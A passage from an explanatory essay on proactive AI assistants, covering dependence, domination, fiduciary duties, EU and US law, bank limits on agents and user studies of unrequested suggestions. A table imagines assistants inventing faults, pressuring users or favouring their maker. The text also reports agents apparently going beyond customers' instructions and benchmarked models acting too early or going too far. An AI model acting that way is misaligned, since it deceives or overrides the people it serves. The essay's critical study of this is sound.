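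*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI in general, describes how this might happen. Over long use, the system gradually takes over what the user used to do for herself. She stops forming her own reasons, putting up with the discomfort of being undecided, and consulting people who might disagree with her.

Proactive assistants add to this worry because they also take over noticing what needs attention. Someone who asks a reactive assistant to explain a letter from the tax office has at least seen that the letter matters. Someone whose proactive assistant flags such letters may get out of the habit of looking for them.

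The second half of the factual premise is that people can't easily leave. Without it, the argument is much weaker, since anyone who felt their memory slipping could switch the assistant off for a month. There are reasons to expect leaving to be hard. After a year, the assistant has stored hundreds of small facts that a rival would have to collect again, and the user may no longer have a working system for keeping track of things. But the critics offer little evidence that people can't leave. Yeung quotes the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's remark that Google's tools, once tasted, are "impossible to live without", which isn't a measurement of how hard it is to stop using them.

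Unrequested help may also have a quicker effect. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that such help can imply workers are less competent or independent, and that it changes who starts and directs the work. The paper cites research by Diebel and colleagues, who found that proactive AI support can make people less confident in their own competence, particularly when the AI appears to know a lot. This reaction might protect some people from dependence, since workers who feel threatened by a tool are less willing to adopt it.

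The obvious reply to the worry about dependence is that people may reasonably delegate. According to Digital Watch, Cukier presented Whittaker with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilization advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking about them. Few people miss memorizing phone numbers, and nobody minds that an executive whose secretary keeps the diary may well get worse at keeping one. Without an assistant, someone with a failing memory may have to depend on a relative instead.

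This reply is more convincing for some abilities than for others. Forgetting how to keep track of the internet bill is a small loss, but deciding which friends to see and which promises matter most is a large part of running one's own life. The reply also assumes that people choose what to delegate, while the critics worry about abilities that people lose without deciding to give them up.

For this reason, *Situating Vulnerability* does not accept a user's apparent consent as evidence of autonomy. This is risky, because a critic who discounts everything contented users say can never be proved wrong. It would be more useful to test whether people can still do the task unaided after some months with an assistant, as experiments on skill loss do for other tools. Researchers could also measure how many of the people who want to stop using the assistant succeed.

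### Domination

The first three arguments would hardly apply to an assistant that kept every secret, made only honest suggestions and left its users as capable as before. Some political philosophers in the "republican" tradition would still object to it. Philip Pettit, who did much to revive that tradition, argues that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but she can do as she likes only because he allows it.

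The maker of an assistant could be in a similar position. It can release an update without its users' agreement that changes which messages count as important or which shops come first. Users are fortunate if it has behaved well so far, but on Pettit's view that doesn't make them free.

Critics of technology rarely use the word "domination", but several come close to the idea. Susser and colleagues worry that people are becoming vulnerable to the "whims" of those who control these systems. Tiwari and Whittaker warn that operating systems are turning into infrastructure that AI companies control, at the expense of users and app developers. Whittaker also objects that confidential computing, which is supposed to shield data while a company's servers process it, leaves providers with the power to decide how much privacy people get. That objection would hold even if the present guarantees were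 excellent. The philosopher John Danaher, in IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, fears that people will be ruled by algorithms they cannot meaningfully control.

On this argument, comparing the assistant to a secretary helps the critics. A secretary who keeps the boss's diary has real influence over the boss, but the boss sets the terms and can dismiss the secretary. The maker of an AI assistant sets its own terms, and as Yeung notes of Facebook, a single change can affect millions of people at once.

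Probably the best reply to the domination argument is that users can dismiss an assistant too. Someone who tries Muse for a week and then deletes it leaves Meta with little power over what they choose afterwards. But this reply works only while leaving is easy and there is a better alternative. It is weaker for an assistant that comes with the phone, since Apple and Google supply the software for nearly all phones. The domination argument can therefore hold even if people lose no skills, but it depends on the other half of the dependence argument, that leaving is hard.

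Another reply is that the argument would also count against banks and email providers, which people already live with even though they could do them a great deal of harm. A republican can answer that this is why the law restricts what banks may do. The argument then supports outside control over the makers of assistants, but not doing without assistants altogether. Researchers can check how much control exists, for example whether users are told about changes to how the assistant ranks messages, or can take its memory of them to a competitor. Such research won't establish whether power that nobody abuses wrongs anyone, and a reader who thinks only actual harm matters will see little to worry about in this argument.

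## The case for proactive help within limits

Some people accept a good part of what both sides say. They want an assistant to be free to point out a forgotten invoice, and they also want its maker to answer for what it reads and recommends. On this view, initiative is acceptable under conditions. Writers stress different ones, but four come up repeatedly:

- The user has knowingly agreed to this kind of help and can easily stop it.
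- The assistant does less on its own when a mistake would be more damaging or harder to undo.
- The maker puts the user's interests ahead of its own.
- The assistant respects the claims of other people, including those who write to its user.

Suppose a user buys a coffee machine for $180, and the receipt in their inbox includes the shop's 30-day refund policy for faulty goods. On day 26, the user complains in a message to a friend that the machine leaks. A proactive assistant connects the message with the receipt and drafts a refund request without being asked.

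### Matching initiative to the stakes

An assistant can inform the user, suggest a step, prepare a draft or act. Under this proposal, it should go no further than the point where a mistake would still be easy to correct. Some financial firms already limit outside software this way. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Customers can have these assistants analyse a portfolio but must approve any trades, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. In Anthropic's Claude Duet, a leak classifier is supposed to reject requests to share the most sensitive tier of information, regardless of approval.

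Simple arithmetic can show when an assistant should ask first. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm that would remain after undoing whatever can be undone, and *c* the burden of interrupting the user. If the user would spot the mistake when asked, the assistant should ask whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a question takes 20 cents' worth of attention. Putting a receipt in the wrong folder does perhaps 10 cents of harm, so the expected loss is half a cent and the assistant should file it without asking. A mistaken refund request might cost the user $40 in postage and phone calls, so the expected loss is $2, ten times the burden of a question, and the assistant should ask.

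The assistant has to estimate *p* and *H* itself, and it may be most confident in the cases it has misunderstood. The formula also depends on users reading what they approve, which they may not do.

A lower-stakes action can be harder to reverse than a higher-stakes one. A user who sends five dollars to a stranger will probably never get it back, while a shop can cancel a $180 refund request if the user changes their mind the same afternoon. An assistant can restore a calendar entry in a second, but information is especially hard to take back once a client has read it in an email.

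For the coffee machine, the rule allows the assistant to write the draft without asking, since the user can delete it. The assistant needs the user's approval to send it, because sending it starts a process with the shop and discloses the fault. It also needs approval to accept store credit, which the user may be unable to exchange for money later. The assistant should leave the message to the friend out of the draft, since the shop only needs to know that the machine leaks.

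Waiting can also harm the user here. If the assistant says nothing for four more days, the user loses the right to the refund, which is the hardest of all the outcomes to reverse. A designer who considered only the risks of acting would make the assistant suggest too little.

The rule doesn't limit what the assistant reads or settle whose interests count when the assistant's maker and the user prefer different outcomes.

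### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed the best-known answer to that conflict. Lawyers, doctors and accountants are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for people who have to trust them. On his blog, Balkinization (2014), he pointed out that they may not disclose a client's sensitive information or exploit it for their own gain, even though a stranger might have a constitutional right to repeat the same facts. Because online services also ask people to trust them with sensitive information, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkinization, 2015) called for treating some of these companies as "information fiduciaries", with special duties towards the people whose data they hold. This would let American lawmakers protect privacy without violating the companies' right to free speech.

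In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog define loyalty as a ban on designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust the company. In written answers to US senators, Hartzog (2023) added that the more exposed people are to language models, the more loyalty lawmakers should demand. By that standard, a company whose assistant reads all of someone's mail would owe that person close to the highest degree of loyalty.

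An assistant can be helpful without being loyal to its user. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a model that withholds information about a competitor's product because the company deploying it prefers that. The model may be helpful in every other way, but in legal terms it would be the company's agent, not the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company can create the same conflict with instructions hidden from users. The law doesn't currently require loyalty to the user, since fiduciary duty doesn't extend to conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026).

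The main critics of Balkin's idea are Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) argue that the comparison with doctors fails because of how online platforms make money. Unlike a doctor, a company like Facebook depends on selling access to the people it serves. Its directors also have duties to shareholders, which may conflict with a duty to users. Khan and Pozen's larger, political worry is that if lawmakers can announce that platforms now have a duty of loyalty, they may feel less need to break up dominant companies or restrict surveillance as a business model.

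Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that corporate law doesn't prevent companies from owing duties to users. This seems right, since directors have to pursue profit within whatever laws apply to the company. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, says on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law and never proposed applying that law directly. Neither reply does much to address the concern that a mild reform will displace a stronger one.

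The newest reply, Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), applies fiduciary duties only to assistants that people use over a long period, not to digital platforms in general. The developer of such an assistant has discretion over things that matter to users, who come to rely on the developer and can't check how it uses that discretion. For Lange, the relationship is fiduciary because the developer has also undertaken to act in the user's interest, if only by designing a product that presents itself that way. The other features aren't enough by themselves, because many employees are in a similar position with their employers. A proactive assistant fits this description better than a social network does, because its selling point is that it acts for the user.

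Lange derives four duties from the relationship:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not subordinate users' interests to its own.
- **Care:** it must look for harms that users can't see for themselves.
- **Good faith:** it must not change the product in ways that defeat what users reasonably expect of it.
- **Candour:** it must tell them about changes that matter.

A person can breach a duty of loyalty without harming anyone. For example, a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. This partly answers the domination argument, which also objects to power that nobody has yet abused. The duty of care is harder to reconcile with that argument, because a developer has to watch users more closely to detect slow harms, and Lange acknowledges that this gives the developer more power over them.

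Lange follows traditional fiduciary law on conflicts of interest. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff who keep users engaged from those who design what users see. If that fails, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict. Lange concedes that neutralising a conflict is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, whereas developers may be training the model itself to keep users engaged. Applied strictly, this approach comes close to Khan and Pozen's conclusion that some business models must end.

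Suppose the assistant's maker earns a commission whenever users spend money at the shop that sold the coffee machine. The maker would then benefit if the user took store credit, which can only be spent there. A loyal assistant would ask for the money back if that was better for the user. The maker could eliminate the conflict by refusing commissions, or neutralise it by not telling the model that drafts refund requests which shops pay them. If neither worked, the maker would have to stop handling refunds from those shops. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would also accept adequate disclosure as a way of dealing with a conflict, but that seems too weak for a suggestion that a busy user approves in two seconds.

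### Obligations to user, developer and society

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". A lawyer's loyalty to a client has a similar limit, because a lawyer may not lie to the court. The paper describes four parties whose interests may conflict: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who don't use the assistant. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Google, which sells its own assistant.

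An assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits them "when they ask to be benefitted" and in the way they expect. Taken literally, this rules out proactive help. But if earlier requests count, someone who told the assistant to look out for refunds has asked for the draft. Someone who only connected an inbox has more reason to be surprised by it. For such cases, Gabriel and colleagues recommend checking in with the user before doing anything unexpected. The refund draft does this well enough, although some users would be more surprised that the assistant had read the message to their friend.

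Gabriel and colleagues list eight ways an assistant can go wrong. In six, it disproportionately favours one party over another, and in the other two, it does harm that benefits nobody. All eight could happen with the refund.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen with the coffee machine |
|---|---|
| Assistant favoured over user | An assistant trained to finish as many tasks as possible pressures the user to return a machine they would rather keep |
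| Assistant favoured over society | To get more claims accepted, it invents faults, and the shop pays |
| User favoured over society | It helps the user claim for a machine the user dropped |
| Developer favoured over user | It recommends store credit because the maker earns a commission |
| Developer favoured over society | The maker files masses of doubtful claims to advertise how much money it recovers |
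| Society favoured over user | An overcautious fraud filter blocks an honest claim |
| User harmed, nobody gains | It enters the wrong order number and the deadline passes |
| Society harmed, nobody gains | It misreads the shop's policy and sends thousands of useless requests |

The list depends heavily on the word "disproportionately" and doesn't specify how cautious the fraud filter should be. Gabriel and colleagues say that principles for such choices should come from fair public deliberation. Until that happens, companies will mostly decide for themselves. The list is still useful for spotting problems that a duty of loyalty wouldn't cover, such as the dropped coffee machine.

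Gabriel and colleagues think that if people come to depend on an assistant for essential tasks, its developer should take care to meet their needs and limit the harm if it withdraws the service. For example, someone who has stopped tracking refund deadlines would need some warning before the assistant stopped doing it. Their account gives less weight to the developer's own interests, so an assistant would still be aligned even if strong privacy protections made it unprofitable.

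### What the law already requires

Lawmakers haven't written a code for proactive assistants, but several existing laws apply to parts of what they do.

| Rule | Does it reach a personal assistant? | Does it reach an employer? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR on consent and purpose | Yes, it binds the maker | Yes, though employees' consent seldom counts |
| GDPR on automated decisions | Rarely | Yes, for example if software alone decides to dismiss someone |
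| EU AI Act on manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act on human oversight | Usually not | From December 2027, if the system evaluates or manages staff |
| US law on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, it binds the maker | Mostly not |
| Rules on employee monitoring | No | Yes, but they vary by country and state |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, but not the company that processes the data for them. Consent must be specific, informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. But consent is only one of six legal grounds, and an assistant's maker may instead be able to argue that it needs the data to provide the service the user signed up for. To process data about the friend who received the complaint about the coffee machine,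 the maker will usually have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the friend's.

The GDPR's rule on purpose probably protects people better than consent does. A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If its assistant reads a receipt to find a refund, the company would need a separate justification to use that receipt to advertise coffee machines. Letters from a clinic get stronger protection, and using them usually requires explicit consent.

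Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as automatically refusing a loan. It hardly applies to a refund request that the user has read and approved. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposals still had to go through the legislative process.

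The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A provider may not use deceptive or subliminal techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Tricking a user into accepting $180 of store credit would probably not count as significant harm, so the ban is much narrower than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

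Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include recruiting and evaluating employees. They don't include drafting a refund request or sorting a worker's own mail, but the same software could become high-risk if an employer used it to rate staff by their messages.

These duties aren't in force yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

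The United States relies mainly on the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a maker promises that its assistant never buys anything without approval, and the assistant makes an unapproved purchase, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. But the Act doesn't require a maker to put users first, and a company that openly favours its business partners may be within the law.

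In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a new investigation of AI companies under these powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies about possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It has not accused either company of wrongdoing, and it has not publicly singled out unrequested suggestions.

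Europeans generally have more protection from monitoring at work than Americans do. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether the employer had warned him. German employers with a works council need its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. American federal law leaves employers largely free to monitor their own systems, although New York and a few other states require them to tell employees. A worker in most states could therefore find that the assistant sorting their inbox also produces records their manager can read.

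### Limits set by banks and shops

Other companies have moved faster than lawmakers. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let in just any outside agent because doing so was too risky for the bank and its customers. Hong reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials but supports data sharing through open banking, which lets customers authorise access without handing over their password. Muse can read balances and transactions in a similar way through a company called Plaid.

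The investment firm Charles Schwab similarly lets outside assistants look up balances and research but not move money, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026). Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said this is because neither the firm nor the customer controls the agent and it is unclear who would have to pay for a mistake. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents had apparently gone beyond customers' instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately confirm this.

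In effect, these banks are giving assistants less initiative where the stakes are higher, whatever the assistants' makers would prefer. The shops' refusals are harder to explain this way, because customers can return most of what they buy. Amazon accused Muse in September of breaking its site's rules and doesn't let it shop there. Amazon earns a lot from advertisements that an agent might ignore, so it has commercial reasons to keep agents out, besides any concern for customers. Yelp admits agents whose providers pay, and Delta has stopped accepting bookings from agents. Walmart has let agents in, according to 송 (2026), in *뱅크오브아메리카, AI 에이전트에 로그인 정보 넘기지 말라 경고…JP모건은 이미 차단*.

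If the shop that sold the coffee machine bars agents, the assistant can still draft the refund request, but the user has to log in and submit it. The ban is a reasonable safeguard against false claims, but it also makes refunds harder to request, which suits a shop that doesn't want to pay them. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. This could help a business tell a customer's agent from an intruder, but it wouldn't settle who pays for mistakes.

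### Objections from makers and critics

The conditions would burden makers. Every approval prompt makes an assistant less convenient, and even Whittaker, a critic, doubts that people would put up with many of them. Lange wants independent reviewers to have access to training data and the developer's own cost estimates, and to be free to publish what they find. Gabriel and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to keep some information secret, for safety or to protect a competitive advantage. A ban on commissions and advertising could also make free assistants harder to offer, which would hurt the people who most need help with paperwork and can least afford a subscription.

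Some of this cost comes from removing a conflict of interest, so it's a weak reason to keep the conflict. The objection is stronger against voluntary promises, because a maker that gives up commissions on its own may lose customers to a cheaper rival that keeps them, whereas a law would bind both.

Critics think the conditions are too weak because they rely on consent that often means very little. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose phone showed a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal. She didn't recall being asked for access to other apps. A colleague reported that Muse's permission to read notifications on Android phones was on by default. Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to such access, and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public. Even if Meta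 is right, one of its own employees hadn't understood what Muse could read, so it seems optimistic to expect the average user to understand it better.

Gabriel and colleagues also doubt that accepting terms at sign-up is enough for an assistant whose uses people can't foresee, and they call for research into ways of renewing consent over time. Asking again whenever the assistant does something new would help, but it would also interrupt users more often. It wouldn't protect the sister, who had no say in whether Muse read her message, so her protection has to come from limits on what Meta may do with that message.

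## Whether suggestions save more time than they cost

Every suggestion takes time to read, including useless ones. Whether a proactive assistant saves time overall depends on how often it is right, how much it helps when it is right, and how much it disturbs the user when it is wrong. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed a rule that combines these factors: software should act unasked only if acting is expected to leave the user better off than waiting.

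### The expected-value rule

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the software either acts or stays quiet. Horvitz gives each outcome a value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help with this item now. Let *b* be the benefit of a wanted suggestion compared with silence, and *c* the cost of an unwanted one compared with silence. Speaking up then brings an expected gain of *p* × *b* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*, so the assistant should speak when

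*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold, which Horvitz calls *p*\*:

*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Here *c* covers the whole cost of a useless suggestion, including the time it takes to get back to what one was doing.

Suppose a user receives 100 emails a day, and 5 of them need action. The assistant's detector catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. It therefore produces an average of 4.5 useful alerts and 9.5 false alarms a day. Although the detector classifies 90% of emails correctly, about two thirds of its alerts are false because most emails don't need action.

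If each useful alert saves 5 minutes, the useful alerts save 22.5 minutes a day. If each false alarm wastes 1 minute, the false alarms waste 9.5 minutes a day, and the user saves 13 minutes overall. If each wastes 3 minutes, they waste 28.5 minutes, and the user loses 6 minutes overall. About 32% of the alerts are useful, which is above the break-even threshold of 17% when a false alarm wastes 1 minute but below the threshold of 37.5% when it wastes 3.

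A more cautious detector can make suggestions save time overall in the second case. For example, it might catch only 60% of the emails that matter but wrongly flag just 2% of the rest.

| Detector | Useful alerts | False alarms | Minutes gained if a false alarm costs 1 | Minutes gained if a false alarm costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 4.5 | 9.5 | 13.0 | −6.0 |
| Cautious | 3.0 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 9.3 |

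When false alarms take little time to deal with, it hardly matters which detector the user has. When they take a lot of time, the user is 15 minutes a day better off with the cautious one. But the cautious detector misses two of the five emails that need action, and if one of them contained a contract to sign by three o'clock, missing it would outweigh the time saved. Using the same *b* for every email ignores such differences in importance.

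*b* is also easy to overestimate. If the user would have noticed half of the important emails anyway, the eager detector's useful alerts save only about 11 minutes, and the daily gain with one-minute false alarms shrinks from 13 minutes to less than 2. Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. A notice disrupts the user less during a coffee break than in the middle of a difficult paragraph, and after the tenth false alarm of the day, the user may switch the assistant off and lose all its later benefits.

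Horvitz applied these ideas in LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that they would want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked a question, or opened the calendar with an appointment already filled in. Much of the design was meant to make mistakes less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week. If the user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also choose a setting in which a red tick on an icon was the only sign that LookOut had a suggestion. When mistakes are less disruptive, an assistant can offer help even when it is less sure the user wants it, so one that interrupts gently can offer help more often.

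### From Lumière to Clippy

Horvitz had already worked on a more ambitious project at Microsoft. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes software that inferred users' goals from their background, their actions in a program and the wording of their questions. It used Bayesian models, which revise the probability of each possible goal as new evidence comes in. It also kept a lasting profile of each user to account for their growing expertise. The prototypes became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, whose best-known character was Clippy.

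Much of this technology reportedly never reached customers. The Office version kept no lasting profile of the user's skills and used fairly simple rules to determine when the character appeared unasked. That would explain the familiar complaint that Clippy offered help with letters to people who had written hundreds. In Horvitz's terms, the product estimated *p* poorly for experienced users and took little account of *c*.

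If so, Clippy's failure is weak evidence against proactive help in general. A language model that can read the letter should estimate *p* far better than Clippy did. But it can't learn from the letter how much an interruption would disrupt the writer, and most recent experiments suggest that this matters at least as much as *p*.

### Timing and frequency

The large Copilot experiment tested help on request, so the clearest controlled evidence on interruptions comes from programming. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 65 students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive ones. All the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

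The standard proactive version could see the student's code. It waited until the student had paused for five seconds, then showed three suggestions as one-line summaries, which the student could expand or ignore. It normally left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. A second version added a button for previewing a suggested change in the code. A third, "persistent" version cut the 20-second wait to five seconds and showed five suggestions at a time.

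| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions helped students pass more of the tests that checked their code. The differences between the three gains are within the margin of error, so the experiment isn't evidence that more frequent suggestions helped less. Students' preferences differed much more clearly. Those with the persistent version often called it distracting or annoying, although they got more done with it than with the ordinary assistant. They opened more suggestions per task and copied fewer than students with the standard version, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

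A suggestion can therefore save time and still be unwelcome. A company that measured only how much work people finished might keep the persistent version, then find that half its customers had turned it off.

The experiment's gains are hard to interpret because the ordinary assistant could not see the students' code, so they had to describe their problem or paste the code into the chat. A reactive assistant with access to the file might have provided much of the same benefit without interrupting anyone. One student preferred the proactive version because it "had more context". Chen and colleagues also removed some guiding prompts from the persistent version, so frequency may not be the only reason students disliked it. The students were also working on short, set tasks, where it is much easier to guess what someone needs than in a working day's email.

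Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professionals doing their own work. They added a proactive assistant to a code editor made by JetBrains, the company that employed two of the researchers and supported the study. Fifteen developers completed five days with it. The assistant offered help at three moments, and the researchers recorded 229 offers:

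- **After a commit**, when a developer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history, developers opened 52% of the 155 offers.
- **After an unclear request** to the editor's AI, they opened 46% of 35 offers.
- **After declining an edit** that the AI had proposed, they opened 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

The researchers took a declined edit as a sign that the developer still needed help, but most developers seem to have considered the matter closed. One compared these offers of help to advertising. Suggestions were better received after commits, which Kuo and colleagues explain by citing earlier research by Shamsi Iqbal and others that found mental workload falls between tasks. For an office assistant, the closest equivalent might be just after a user sends an email or leaves a meeting.

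Horvitz's rule can be applied to these figures if every offer that a developer opened counts as wanted, which is a generous assumption. If a wanted offer saves five minutes and an unwanted one wastes three, offers are worth making when more than 37.5% of them are wanted. By that measure, offers would be worth making after commits but not after declined edits.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code offered proactively, against 101 seconds for code they had asked for. This difference may overstate the time saved, because it leaves out suggestions that developers neither accepted nor copied. More of the proactive suggestions were also ready-made changes, which are quicker to deal with than examples that a developer has to adapt. Developers may also save their harder problems for when they ask.

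Two thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable. The researchers had no objective measure of whether the code improved. The assistant was active on 18 computers on the first day but only 8 on the fifth, so the later results may come disproportionately from people who liked it. Developers also disagreed about how much initiative they wanted, so a single threshold would not have suited them all. One suggested an automatic review after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offers.

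Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of bad timing in *Oops, Not Now*. They tested PEARL, an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, on ten people with computer science training. By default, PEARL commented each time the player linked parts of the puzzle, with no minimum gap between comments. Four participants objected to the interruptions, and at least five minimized or abandoned the tool. One complained that it gave feedback "even though you haven't finished your updates".

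Several of the same players liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. Li and colleagues saw a resemblance to Clippy and concluded that such helpers should wait for the player by default. That conclusion may be too strong for office software. People who solve puzzles for pleasure have a special reason to resent hints, and PEARL did not assess whether a comment was worth the interruption. Programming and puzzles also demand long stretches of concentration, while someone sorting email is already switching between subjects and may lose less from one more alert.

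### Unrequested help and self-image

Unwanted help has drawbacks other than lost time, because an offer of help can imply that the other person needs it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, by Dana Harari and Ofra Amir, tests this in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. Participants read a short scenario and imagined preparing a presentation for a client.

In the first experiment, 761 people imagined receiving help they had or hadn't asked for, from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", with higher scores meaning they felt more threatened. Taylor's help scored an average of 1.83 when people had asked for it and 2.83 when they hadn't. For ChatGPT the rise was much smaller, from 2.37 to 2.70, partly because people found ChatGPT's help more threatening than Taylor's even when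 they had asked for it.

The second experiment, with 571 people, used an imaginary AI add-on for PowerPoint. The average threat score was 2.47 when participants had asked for help, 2.93 when the add-on offered to help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without asking. The last two scores are too close to tell apart, so asking first did not make unrequested help less threatening. An approval prompt may protect users from a bad action without making them feel any less second-guessed.

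People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help or use the tool in future. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of using ChatGPT again at an average of 66 after requested help and 57 after unrequested help.

These are reactions to imagined events, and Harari and Amir chose a presentation because it puts a person's competence on display. A message that begins "Hey, let me help you with this" is also more presumptuous than a note that the internet bill has gone up. Few people take pride in monitoring their internet bill, and someone who installed an assistant to do it expects to hear from it. The threat is more likely to matter when an assistant offers an unrequested draft of work that its user takes pride in doing well, or when an employer turns the assistant on for everyone.

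Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI. Participants generally reported a stronger sense of ownership and more job satisfaction when the AI was less proactive. A less competent AI had much the same effects. Some of the discomfort may therefore come from seeing a machine do the work well, and better-timed suggestions wouldn't remove that.

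### Favourable ratings and novelty

People tend to rate suggestions more positively outside the situations in which they would receive them. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that offers help such as bus times when the wearer approaches a stop. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. They then rated suggestions that the system had generated from the recordings. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied and willing to use the assistant in daily life. Fifteen said it was not intrusive, and the other five were neutral.

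The volunteers appear to have rated the suggestions afterwards, when there was nothing left to interrupt, so their answers are weak evidence about *c*. Their average age was 24, and nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant before, which may have made the experience more exciting than it would be after a month. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pro²Assist*, report a similarly high figure for step-by-step help with tasks such as making tea. Of their 20 participants, 90% found it useful, and those who didn't know the task agreed especially strongly.

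The ProAgent study is more informative about what counts as a false alarm. Participants might accept a reminder to get up and move at a moment they hadn't marked as suitable for one. People can't always say in advance what help they want, so counting every unexpected suggestion as a false alarm overstates the assistant's errors. One participant, however, wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap everyday goods, and the software needed feedback to make that distinction.

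Yang and colleagues also removed the component that holds back suggestions when the user isn't paying attention to the relevant object or has just had a similar reminder. The number of reminders nearly doubled, while the main accuracy score hardly changed. Someone comparing only the accuracy scores would miss a difference that users would notice.

Novelty can also make an assistant less appealing, because a new one has not yet adapted to its user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on the preferences of simulated people and then let it adapt to 34 real people, who reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort over several sessions as it learned from their feedback. Short studies could therefore exaggerate either the appeal or the annoyance of proactive help, depending on whether users get bored faster than the assistant learns.

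### How often AI models speak too soon

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on when to intervene, using 400 scenarios and the emails, calendars, chats, contacts and payment records of 50 fictional people. In each scenario a need develops over time, such as someone lacking supplies for an upcoming trip. At various points, a model could look up more information and then choose to stay silent, alert the person, prepare something or act. Finding that supplies are missing might justify a reminder, but it wouldn't give the model permission to buy them.

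Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. They accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Interventions that came too early were almost three times as common as those that came too late. The table shows results for the five proprietary models, as percentages of all their responses.

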